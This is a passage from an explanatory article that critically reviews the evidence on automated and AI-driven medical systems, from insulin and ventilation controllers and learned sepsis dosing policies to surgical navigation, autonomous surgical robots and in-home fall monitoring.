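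The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards were the first to make automated insulin delivery the preferred method for type 1 diabetes, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of Provider-Level Barriers to Prescribing Diabetes Technology*. Even so, Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien (2026) report in *Standards of Care to Practice* that fewer than 30% of patients use the recommended insulin technology. In *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes*, Maaz, Maaz and colleagues (2026) argue that the software should be compared with the care people actually get, with long gaps between appointments, rather than with an ideal specialist who is always available. They would leave routine dose adjustment in type 1 diabetes to the algorithm and reserve specialists for pregnancy, illness, equipment failure and repeated low blood sugar. They don't extend this to type 2 diabetes as a whole, where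 the choice of medicine depends on heart and kidney disease, frailty and many other factors that a glucose sensor cannot measure.

### Closed-loop ventilation

A ventilator has to manage several variables at once, and nobody can simply switch it off when something goes wrong. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a trial summary for intensive care doctors, explains how one closed-loop model, INTELLiVENT-ASV, manages these variables with two loops. One loop adjusts the amount of air per minute to keep carbon dioxide in the patient's breath within limits, and chooses the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work. The other uses blood oxygen readings to adjust the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.

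Clinicians choose the targets from presets for different conditions, such as brain injury, and can override them at any time. As patients begin to breathe on their own, the machine reduces support step by step. If breathing stops or oxygen drops, it restores the previous level. Clinicians decide when to remove the breathing tube.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige et al., 2026) tested this system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The trial, called ACTiVE, randomized adults within an hour of starting ventilation. The analysis compared 602 patients on closed-loop ventilation with 599 whose ventilators staff adjusted under a strict protocol. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.

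The median was 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within 28 days, 37.2% of patients died with the closed loop and 36.5% without it. Survivors in the closed-loop group spent slightly longer on the ventilator (3.3 days against 2.6), though the uncertainty range for the difference just reaches zero.

The safety results, however, mostly favored the closed loop. Severe oxygen shortage occurred in 16.0% of closed-loop patients and 21.1% of the others. Fewer closed-loop patients also needed rescue treatment, mainly being turned onto their front (14.4% against 20.3%). Neither difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The closed loop also kept patients in a better range of settings, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis.

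The trial found no detectable advantage of automated ventilation over care by staff who checked at least three times a day whether each patient was ready to breathe with less help. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation, which is a little strong because the data are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher. Units with fewer or less experienced staff might gain more from the machine. It might also save nurses' time, which the trial did not report.

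About a fifth of the 1,514 randomized patients were left out of the analysis because the researchers could not get their written consent afterwards. The proportion left out was similar in both groups, so the exclusions probably did not favour either one.

### Blood pressure, fluids and anaesthesia

Norepinephrine, a drug that tightens blood vessels, raises blood pressure within minutes, so delay is less of a problem than with insulin. Staff usually adjust the infusion by hand. Patients may spend about half their treatment time with a mean blood pressure outside the range of 60 to 80 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), according to *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*.

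Controllers are better at keeping blood pressure near its target. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a controller by Rinehart and colleagues that was tested in 250 simulated cases. It kept pressure within 5 mmHg of a target of 70 for 99.5% of the time in stable patients and 88.6% in unstable ones. In the randomized trials of real patients pooled by Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, automatic control increased time in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced time with low pressure by 18 points.

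These effects are large, but they come from five trials with 176 patients in total, most of whom the researchers observed for a few hours during or after surgery. The trials found no significant difference in complications or time in intensive care. With so few patients, the risk of a major complication under closed-loop control could have been from 0.15 to 3.44 times the risk under manual control.

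In a 2008 trial by Merouani and colleagues, a controller using fuzzy logic (approximate rules drawn from clinicians' experience) reduced norepinephrine as patients recovered from septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that the median duration of shock was 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. But the trial counted shock as over when the drug was stopped, and the controller can lower the dose as soon as blood pressure allows, whereas a doctor or nurse does so on the next visit to the bed. The patients may therefore not have recovered any sooner. By day 28, the controller group had spent a median of 3 days out of intensive care, compared with 7 in the other group, a difference well within chance for 39 patients.

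One of the pooled trials, by Joosten and colleagues, also automated fluid management. In 38 surgical patients, combining it with a norepinephrine controller reduced low blood pressure during the operation. The median stay in recovery or intensive care was nine hours in both groups.

In anaesthesia, electrodes on the forehead typically record brain activity, and software converts it into an index of how deeply the patient is asleep. The controller adjusts the anaesthetic to keep the index in range. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten et al., 2020) reports a randomized trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over that compared manual control with three independent controllers for anaesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of thinking and memory had dropped by one point in the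 manual group and not at all in the automated group. The trial at least measured an outcome patients care about, but one point is a small difference, and because the three controllers were tested together, the trial can't show which one was responsible.

All these devices depend on their sensor, and a plausible wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one. If somebody lowers the bed by 10 centimetres and leaves the blood pressure sensor on its stand, the reading drops by about 7 mmHg although the patient's pressure hasn't changed. A controller with a tolerance of 5 mmHg would then give more norepinephrine. If the sensor fails, an insulin pump can usually pause for a while without much harm, but a patient in shock may be in danger within minutes of the norepinephrine stopping, so a norepinephrine controller has to hold its last rate and call a person quickly.

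### Time in target and survival

The benefit of an automatic controller depends on whether reaching its target improves patients' health. In diabetes, there is strong evidence that tighter glucose control over years prevents damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, so more time in the target range is a fair stand-in for better health. For blood pressure during surgery and intensive care, much of the evidence is only a correlation. Patients with low pressure more often suffer kidney and heart damage, but sicker patients also have lower pressure, so the low pressure may not be what causes the damage.

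A device that keeps blood glucose within its target range can still harm patients if the range is badly chosen. The NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) assigned about 6,100 intensive care patients to tight glucose control, at 81 to 108 mg/dL, or to a looser limit of 180 mg/dL. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group.

### Treatment rules learned from old records

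With a PID controller, people choose the target and the drug. Reinforcement learning is a method in which software works out the treatment rule itself. The state is a description of the patient at one moment, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and current doses. The action is what to do next, and the reward is a number that says how well things went. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The software looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards for less:

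G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much weight future outcomes have in the policy's objective. With hourly steps, an outcome 48 hours away keeps 62% of its weight if γ = 0.99 and 9% if γ = 0.95.

Medical systems generally learn from records of what doctors did, because they can't be allowed to try millions of bad treatments on patients the way game-playing software tries bad moves. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018. It sorted patients with sepsis into 750 states and every four hours chose one of 25 combinations of doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs, such as norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure). Its reward depended on whether the patient survived.

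In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the software would have recommended. This finding attracted much attention and later led to a safety case, but it is weak evidence that the policy saves lives. Mildly ill patients need little treatment, so their doctors' doses easily match the software's, and a match is partly a sign that the patient wasn't very sick.

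### Why old records are a poor test of a new policy

Records contain the results of what doctors did, not of what the policy would have done. Importance weighting tries to bridge this gap by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. The weight of one patient's stay is a product over all its decisions:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

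Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards:

V = Σ(w × G) / Σw

Suppose doctors start a drug in 10% of patients in a certain state, and the new policy would start it in 90%. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each untreated one 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Out of 100 patients, the ten treated ones carry 90% of the total weight. One more or one fewer death among those ten changes the estimated mortality by nine percentage points. If the same decision is repeated, only about one patient in 100 will have received the drug both times, with a weight of 81.

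Long stays make this worse. If a policy recommends exactly one action at each decision and doctors agree with it 98% of the time, their decisions will match it throughout for only about 9% of patients with 120 hourly decisions (0.98¹²⁰), and the other patients will get a weight of zero.

More records can reduce this uncertainty, but they don't fix confounding, which occurs when an unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The probabilities b(a|s) depend only on the recorded state. If doctors started the drug early in patients who looked stronger than their recorded measurements suggested, the method will overestimate the drug's benefit, because those patients were likely to do better anyway.

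### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses a smaller problem than the AI Clinician did. Doctors have little guidance on when to add vasopressin, a second drug they may use when norepinephrine isn't enough. Each hour, the policy chooses whether to start it. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a substance that builds up in shock) and an organ failure score.

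The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). The estimated reward, calculated by importance weighting, was higher for the policy than for the doctors' decisions. In a second analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

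The researchers checked this result more thoroughly than usual. They tested whether agreement with the policy predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time, which it cannot cause, and found no significant link. They also calculated that a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of agreement and the chance of death by about 46% to explain the whole result. By the same formula, a factor that raised both by roughly 27% would be enough to make chance a plausible explanation. The data did not include how quickly surgeons drained the source of an infection, which could well have an effect of that size.

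The result also depends on the researchers' choices. With two-hour instead of one-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the findings were no longer statistically significant. With γ at 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its range included 1, which means no effect.

The reward may favour vasopressin. The drug raises blood pressure and lets staff reduce norepinephrine, and the policy earns points for both, even if the patient is no more likely to survive.

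The policy also overlapped little with real practice. For 2,362 patients, the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, but the starting hour matched for only 338. If all 2,362 belong to the group of 10,217, the counts imply that doctors followed the policy throughout in about 850 cases, or 8%. In about 500 of those, the policy never recommended the drug and doctors never started it.

Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, as The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes. Those trials did not test this timing rule, but they make a large benefit from it less likely. Rimawi (2025) attributes survival to how sick patients are when they start the drug, not to the exact timing, in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement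 learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### Tests on new patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomized trials are needed before the vasopressin model is used at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. A trial could show its recommendations to doctors in some hospitals and not in others, which would keep the system at A1. Doctors would ignore some of the recommendations, so the trial would measure the effect of offering them, which may be smaller than the effect of following them.

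Insulin dosing in hospital is further along. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a learned dosing policy on 16 patients in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. The patients' average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) during treatment, but hospital patients on insulin often improve anyway, and 16 people are too few to reveal rare overdoses. Maaz and colleagues cite a larger, randomized trial by Ying and colleagues (2025), in which AI-assisted insulin adjustment for 149 hospital patients was no worse over five days than adjustment by senior diabetes specialists, within the trial's allowed margin.

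## Guidance and robots in the operating room

An insulin pump works from a single number, whereas a machine that helps with an operation has to recognize tissue in video. If the machine also operates, it has to cut or hold that tissue without damaging anything a millimetre or two away.

Most surgical robots neither make decisions nor move on their own. The best-known is the da Vinci, with over 10,000 units in hospitals, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from inside the patient, and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms copy these movements with small instruments and filter out hand tremor. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes such machines as passive instruments that amplify human skill.

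### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci in ordinary use |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the instrument throughout, and the robot guides or limits it | A robot arm that keeps a dentist's drill on the planned line |
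| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, and the robot carries it out while the surgeon monitors | A robot that mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and a person selects or approves it | A prostate robot whose software suggests which tissue to remove |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in routine use |
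| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation without a person | None |

The biggest change comes between levels 1 and 2. At level 1 the surgeon always has a hand on the instrument. At level 2 the surgeon can start and stop the robot, but the robot makes all the movements in between, so the surgeon has to notice a mistake before correcting it.

Level 1 robots are already common in some fields. According to The Robot Report, more than 100,000 holes have been drilled with one dental robot, Yomi. Yang and colleagues thought in 2017 that a few devices had reached level 3. In *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, Gültekin, Karabük and Köse (2021) found that partly autonomous systems were gradually entering clinical use. But *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, places most commercial systems at level 0.

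A level describes a task, so the same robot can have different levels. The da Vinci is at level 0 in hospitals, but researchers have also connected it to software that moves its arms. These levels do not cover software that only displays information. Such guidance is A1 on the action scale because the surgeon makes every cut, but a wrong label can still lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

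### How software labels anatomy in live video

Researchers at University College London have built a guidance system for operations on the pituitary, a marble-sized gland at the base of the brain. The gland lies just below the optic nerves and close to the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. Surgeons reach it through the nose with an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera.

*Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) describes a model trained on videos of past operations in which researchers had outlined the vessels and nerves. The model learned to assign each point of an image to a structure. During an operation, a computer in the room runs the model on the endoscope's video and shows the structures' outlines on a screen.

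The camera can't see through tissue, so when the system marks a hidden artery, it estimates the artery's position from what is visible and from where arteries ran in the training videos. Its estimates are therefore likely to be worst in patients with unusual anatomy, whose surgeons need the most help.

An earlier version of the model learned from 640 images taken from 64 operations. On new still images, its outlines scored 79.1% on a standard measure of overlap with the correct ones, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. It is hard to tell from this score how safe the outlines are. If the correct area is a circle 10 millimetres across, and the model draws a circle of the same size that covers 79% of it, the drawn circle is about 1.7 millimetres off, which could matter a great deal next to an artery. But an outline could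 get the same score by being exact near the artery and wrong where nothing important lies.

With the model's help, the average accuracy of people's outlines rose from 70.7% to 77.5%, and that of medical students' outlines from 66.2% to 78.9%. The students ended up about as accurate as the model alone, which suggests that they mostly accepted its outlines and might have accepted wrong ones too.

The team then tested whether guidance improves an operation. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 15 trainees and four expert neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without the system, at least two weeks apart. The average score for surgical technique was 19.8 with guidance and 17.3 without it. The surgeons also rated their workload higher with guidance, at 26.4 compared with 22.3, probably in part because the outlines gave them something else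 to watch.

Trainees gained 2.6 points and the four experts gained about 2.0, going by the published averages. The study concludes that the gain depended on experience, with trainees improving and experts remaining stable, but it included too few experts to show that guidance helps them less.

Similar tools exist for other operations. Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* describes one that a London hospital used while removing part of a patient's bowel. The surgeon, Kapil Sahnan, said he hoped that showing hidden structures would prevent errors. His hope is reasonable, but one operation is not enough to show whether the tool does this.

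### The London pituitary operation

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London used UCL's technology while removing an 11-millimetre pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, a 48-year-old man at risk of going blind. The hospital announced the operation in August. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that the surgeons removed the tumour and that Hibbert could see the whole room clearly when he woke.

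The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, reports that the system tracked the instruments and marked the likely positions of vessels and nerves on a second screen. The surgeons stayed in control throughout. The operation shows that the software can run during real surgery and that the patient can do well.

It cannot show that the AI saved Hibbert's sight, because removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves can restore vision with or without AI. brainstrust, a charity for people with brain tumours, makes the same point, and adds that doctors do not technically class pituitary tumours as brain tumours. Major vessel injury, the complication that guidance might most obviously prevent, happens in 0.5% to 2% of these operations, according to The Morning, so at least 98 out of 100 patients would avoid it anyway.

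*Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, a series of six cases from the same team, is more informative because it includes failures. The six patients may include Hibbert. The system worked in four operations. In the other two, it failed before surgery began because a fault kept making it restart. The team saw no harm from the AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon. Between cases, the team added more anatomical structures, including the carotid arteries, and enlarged the training data.

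In that series the AI was a teaching aid on a secondary monitor, which left the surgeon's main view clear. A registered study at the hospital goes further, showing the labels on tablets to trainee surgeons and nurses but not to the lead surgeon, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations. This is a sensible way to find faults early, but we can learn very little about the AI from a good patient outcome, since the lead surgeon may hardly have looked at the labels.

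The registered study aims for 30 patients and has no comparison group. If major vessel injury occurs in 1% of operations, there would be no such injury in 30 operations about 74% of the time, even if the guidance had no effect. Incomplete removal of the tumour would be easier to study because it is more common, with a chance of 25% to 50% according to The Morning.

### Injuries reported with the TruDi navigation system

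Surgical navigation systems, a different kind of guidance, have been on the market for years. They track the instruments and display their position relative to the patient's anatomy, much as a car's navigation system shows the car's position on a map. If the displayed position is wrong, the surgeon may believe an instrument is in a safe place while it is touching an artery.

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines what happened after the change.

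The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change. Between the change and November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were reportedly injured. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

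Two other patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury.

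Reports per year rose roughly ninefold after the change, which is a good reason to investigate but does not establish that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, while other incidents go unreported. Reports often lack detail, and some details are blacked out as trade secrets.

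Even an accurate report may not show what went wrong. The AI could have mislabelled the anatomy, the tracking could have slipped, or the surgeon could have injured an artery while the display was correct. To tell these apart, investigators would need the device's logs, the software version, whether the AI functions were on, and the instrument's true position. They could then compare injury rates per operation with the old and new software.

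Those gaps don't show that the product is safe either. Integra's statement about the lack of evidence could be true of a safe device or of a dangerous one that nobody has examined properly. Newer products may be harder to investigate. Albany Med's *First to Use AI-Powered Surgical System to Refine Complex Brain Surgery* describes a Medtronic platform that combines navigation, robotics and AI, so an investigator would have more components to tell apart.

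### Robots that carry out an approved plan

Some robots have operated on people at level 2 for decades. They suit tasks where a surgeon can specify the result in advance, which is easiest with bone because it keeps its shape.

Surgeons first used ROBODOC on a person in 1992. It cuts the cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip. The surgeon uses a scan taken before the operation to choose the implant and its position. In the operating room, staff fix the leg in place, and the system matches the bone to the scan. The robot then mills the planned shape while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it.

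Patients can do worse after robotic surgery even when the robot cuts accurately. Honl and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients in Germany to hip replacement with the ROBODOC robot or by hand. The team had to finish 13 of the 74 robotic operations by hand because the system failed. Among the 61 patients whose operation the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 in the manual group. Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage during the robotic operations. The plan specified the shape of the bone, which the robot cut well, but did not cover the surrounding muscle.

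Robots can also remove soft tissue that stays roughly in place and can be imaged during the procedure. In Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon marks on live ultrasound which tissue to remove. A robot then moves a high-pressure water jet along the marked outline. The surgeon watches the ultrasound and can stop the jet at any time.

Gilling and colleagues (2018) compared the robot in 181 men with the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes the tissue with an electrically heated wire. Six months later, symptoms had improved about equally in both groups. Removing the tissue took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 without it. The whole operation took nearly as long with the robot (33 minutes) as without it (36 minutes), because people still had to set up the machine and stop the bleeding. The manufacturer funded the trial.

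A newer version of the prostate robot uses AI to suggest the outline, which the surgeon approves or changes. Its planning fits level 3, but Yang and colleagues also expected a level 3 robot to work without close oversight, and the surgeon still watches this one the whole time. All these machines are A2 on the action scale because a person authorizes the plan and supervises the cutting. Patients depend on the surgeon to check the outline well, because if the approved outline is 3 millimetres too wide, even an accurate robot will remove the extra tissue.

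### SRT-H and how it removes a gallbladder

Most soft tissue moves when an instrument touches it, so a plan made beforehand soon becomes outdated. SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, instead chooses each movement based on what its cameras show. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the removal of pig gallbladders outside the body. The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins University, concentrated on the phase in which the surgeon puts clips on the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, then cuts between the clips. They divided this phase into 17 steps.

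SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot and consists of a high-level and a low-level policy. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images and produces a task instruction, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a correction, such as to move the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether the correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the correction if it is needed and the task instruction otherwise. It combines this with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

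Instructions in ordinary language make the robot easier to supervise, because a surgeon can read what it is about to attempt and replace the instruction with a spoken one. But the instruction doesn't specify exactly where the robot will put the clip, and the surgeon has only three seconds to read it and object.

Both parts learned by imitating people. A robot that copies only good demonstrations has a known weakness. Once it drifts off course, it is in a situation its training never covered, and its next movement may be worse. The team therefore also set up bad situations on purpose, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person recovered. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000 demonstrations. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that appears to contain the same recordings, has a similar number from 34 gallbladders.

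That is about 31 demonstrations of each step per gallbladder, so the data cover a wide range of movements but the anatomy of only 34 gallbladders.

The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders not used in its training. It completed all 17 steps on every one, and nobody corrected its movements. People loaded new clips and changed the tools while the robot paused, as a nurse would. The task left out much of the operation, including exposing the duct and artery and freeing the gallbladder from the liver.

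The individual predictions were less reliable than the perfect result suggests. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 97% accuracy for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the correction, which the model chose from 18 types of movement. With a prediction every three seconds, 97% accuracy means about one wrong next-step instruction every 100 seconds. The operations still succeeded because the robot could look again and try something else.

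Videos on the project's website show the robot correcting its errors. In one, the clip applier reaches around both tubes, then the robot moves it to hold only one. In others, the applier overshoots or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again. It corrected all three errors before they caused harm. But a surgeon can't undo a cut through the wrong tube, and the most feared mistake in this operation is cutting the main bile duct, which drains the liver. Success at recovering from missed grasps is weak evidence of how often SRT-H would make that mistake.

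In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. Both used modified instruments that made the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that they could work on the same tissue.

Eight successes also don't rule out a fairly high failure rate, since a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Axel Krieger, who leads the work, called it a proof of concept. According to The Robot Report, the team wants to train the system on other operations and eventually have it perform a complete one. On the scales used for other systems, SRT-H is A3 because it acted without confirmation, and M1 because it did so only in a laboratory.

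### Suturing, and robots in live pigs

Sewing tissue together is harder than clipping it, because the robot has to pass a curved needle through soft edges and manage a loose thread. *SutureBot* (2025) says the tasks in SRT-H require notably less dexterity and calls complete autonomous suturing an unsolved problem, although robots could already do single steps such as picking up the needle or tying a knot. GR00T-H, a newer model for medical robots, has since completed a whole suturing benchmark, but only in 25% of attempts. The other models tested never completed it.

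Krieger's earlier robot, STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot), stitched tissue inside a live pig during keyhole surgery in 2022. According to New Atlas, it had much more guidance than SRT-H because staff marked the tissue and the robot followed a set plan. STAR also relied on a special endoscope that picks up the markers in near-infrared light, whereas SRT-H uses ordinary colour video. However, SRT-H worked on tissue that did not bleed or breathe, so neither result shows that a robot can operate on a living body with as little preparation as SRT-H needed.

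### What a living patient adds

Bleeding is the most serious added difficulty. Blood covers the structures that the software has to recognize, and it keeps flowing while the robot computes its next action. The SRT-H team tested part of this by colouring the tissue with red dye, which the model had not seen in training, and it still performed well. But the dye only changed how the tissue looked, and the 17 steps did not include any response to bleeding. If an artery opens, the robot has to find the source, clear the blood away and close the vessel within seconds. It may also have to stop so that the surgeon can open the abdomen.

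Surgeons free the gallbladder from the liver using instruments that cut or seal tissue with heat, which produces smoke. The smoke can hide the tissue just when the instrument's tip is most dangerous. In their survey of medical systems that act in the physical world, Zhang and colleagues list blood, blocked views, unsteady light and changes in organ shape as problems for software that recognizes anatomy. These often occur together in surgery. For example, when a surgeon burns a bleeding vessel closed, there is smoke as well as blood.

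Tissue also moves with every breath. At 15 breaths a minute, two seconds of planned movement last half a breath. If the robot aims a clip at the duct's starting position, the clip may close beside it, unless the robot updates its aim before the two seconds are up or times the movement to the breathing. Bone-cutting robots avoid this problem by holding the bone still, but a surgeon can't hold a liver still.

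Extra cameras can help with depth and blocked views, but the wrist cameras that SRT-H uses are hard to fit through the small openings of keyhole surgery. A version for patients might have to use only the endoscope.

Unusual anatomy is a different problem because it can mislead the robot even when the view is clear. In some people the duct from the gallbladder runs close alongside the main bile duct, or there is a second artery. If a variation occurs in one patient in 50, a training set of 34 has an even chance of containing no example, and a test set of eight has about an 85% chance. The robot could then clip the wrong tube with high confidence. A surgeon who is unsure can dissect further, take an X-ray of the ducts or ask a colleague, whereas SRT-H's corrections are small movements towards a target it has already chosen.

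### Humanoid robots in the operating room

In July 2026 surgeons removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by remotely controlling a humanoid robot nicknamed Surgie (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*). Surgie is therefore at level 0, like the da Vinci, although headlines such as ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could suggest that it operated by itself.

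*US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) reports that the team used the G1, a general-purpose robot from the Chinese company Unitree, partly because it is relatively cheap and already on sale. The G1 held laparoscopic instruments made for human hands, whereas a da Vinci surgical robot needs its own. A robot that can use a hospital's existing tools might also do other jobs between operations. The team operated on two pigs, which is enough to show that the procedure is possible but too few to compare its complication rate with that of ordinary surgery.

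A proposal from the same month is to start humanoid robots on low-risk tasks in the operating room. This makes sense, because dropping a box of gloves does less harm than dropping a needle into the abdomen. The robots could also load clips and change tools for systems such as SRT-H, which still needs a person to do both.

The risk of a task depends on how close it is to the patient. Fetching a sealed package from a cupboard is fairly safe if the robot keeps clear of people and cables. Handing instruments to the surgeon is riskier, because the robot could touch something unsterile without anyone noticing, or pass a clip of the wrong size. Holding the camera is riskier than it may look, because the surgeon relies on its picture to operate, and a sudden movement during a cut could be dangerous.

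## Monitoring and assistance in the home

At home there is often no professional nearby to correct a machine's mistake, and the machine also has less information to work with.

*Machine learning methods for detecting urinary tract infection* describes a typical installation for people with dementia in Surrey, England. It had six motion sensors, including one on the pill box or drawer, as well as pressure sensors on the bed and a chair, a front-door sensor and an electricity monitor. Such sensors can detect that somebody went through the bathroom door but can't identify the person. The participants received at least ten hours of care a week from relatives or paid carers, so some of the recorded movement came from visitors. More trips to the bathroom can be a sign of a urinary infection, but they can also occur because a guest is staying in the home.

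Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing simpler homes. A year-long Swiss study, *Evaluation of 1-Year in-Home Monitoring Technology*, admitted only people who lived alone and had no pets. *A system for monitoring the functional status of older adults*, which used data from 20 people in Oldenburg, Germany, had similar rules. A system that works in such homes may do worse where a couple shares a bed or a dog crosses the hall at night.

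Routines also differ between people, so getting up three times a night is normal for one person and a warning sign in another. The Australian system tested in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the first 21 days to learn how each resident usually moves about, washes, dresses and prepares meals. Care staff aimed to check the results every working day, and made contact if a resident's pattern was unusual two days running. This is fast enough to notice a slow decline but much too slow to respond to a fall. If a resident is already unwell during the first 21 days, the system will treat the effects of the illness as normal.

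### A graded response to a suspected fall

A system that suspects a fall can ask the resident, wait for an answer, call a relative and, if necessary, call emergency services. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built most of this sequence around a four-legged companion robot. A separate camera and microphone look for four signs: a sudden drop of the body (F), lying down for five seconds (L), closed eyes for five seconds (E), and distress phrases such as "I fell" (V). Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the software combines them into a risk score:

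R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

Any of the four signs starts a check. The robot stops moving, a light turns yellow, and the robot asks, "Are you okay?" The resident has 60 seconds to answer if R is below 0.70, 40 seconds if it is at least 0.70 but below 0.90, and 20 seconds if it is 0.90 or higher. Saying "okay" ends the check. If the resident says "help," or when the time runs out without an answer, an alarm sounds immediately and the software can email or text chosen contacts, but it does not call an ambulance.

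Later signs can bring the deadline forward but never push it back:

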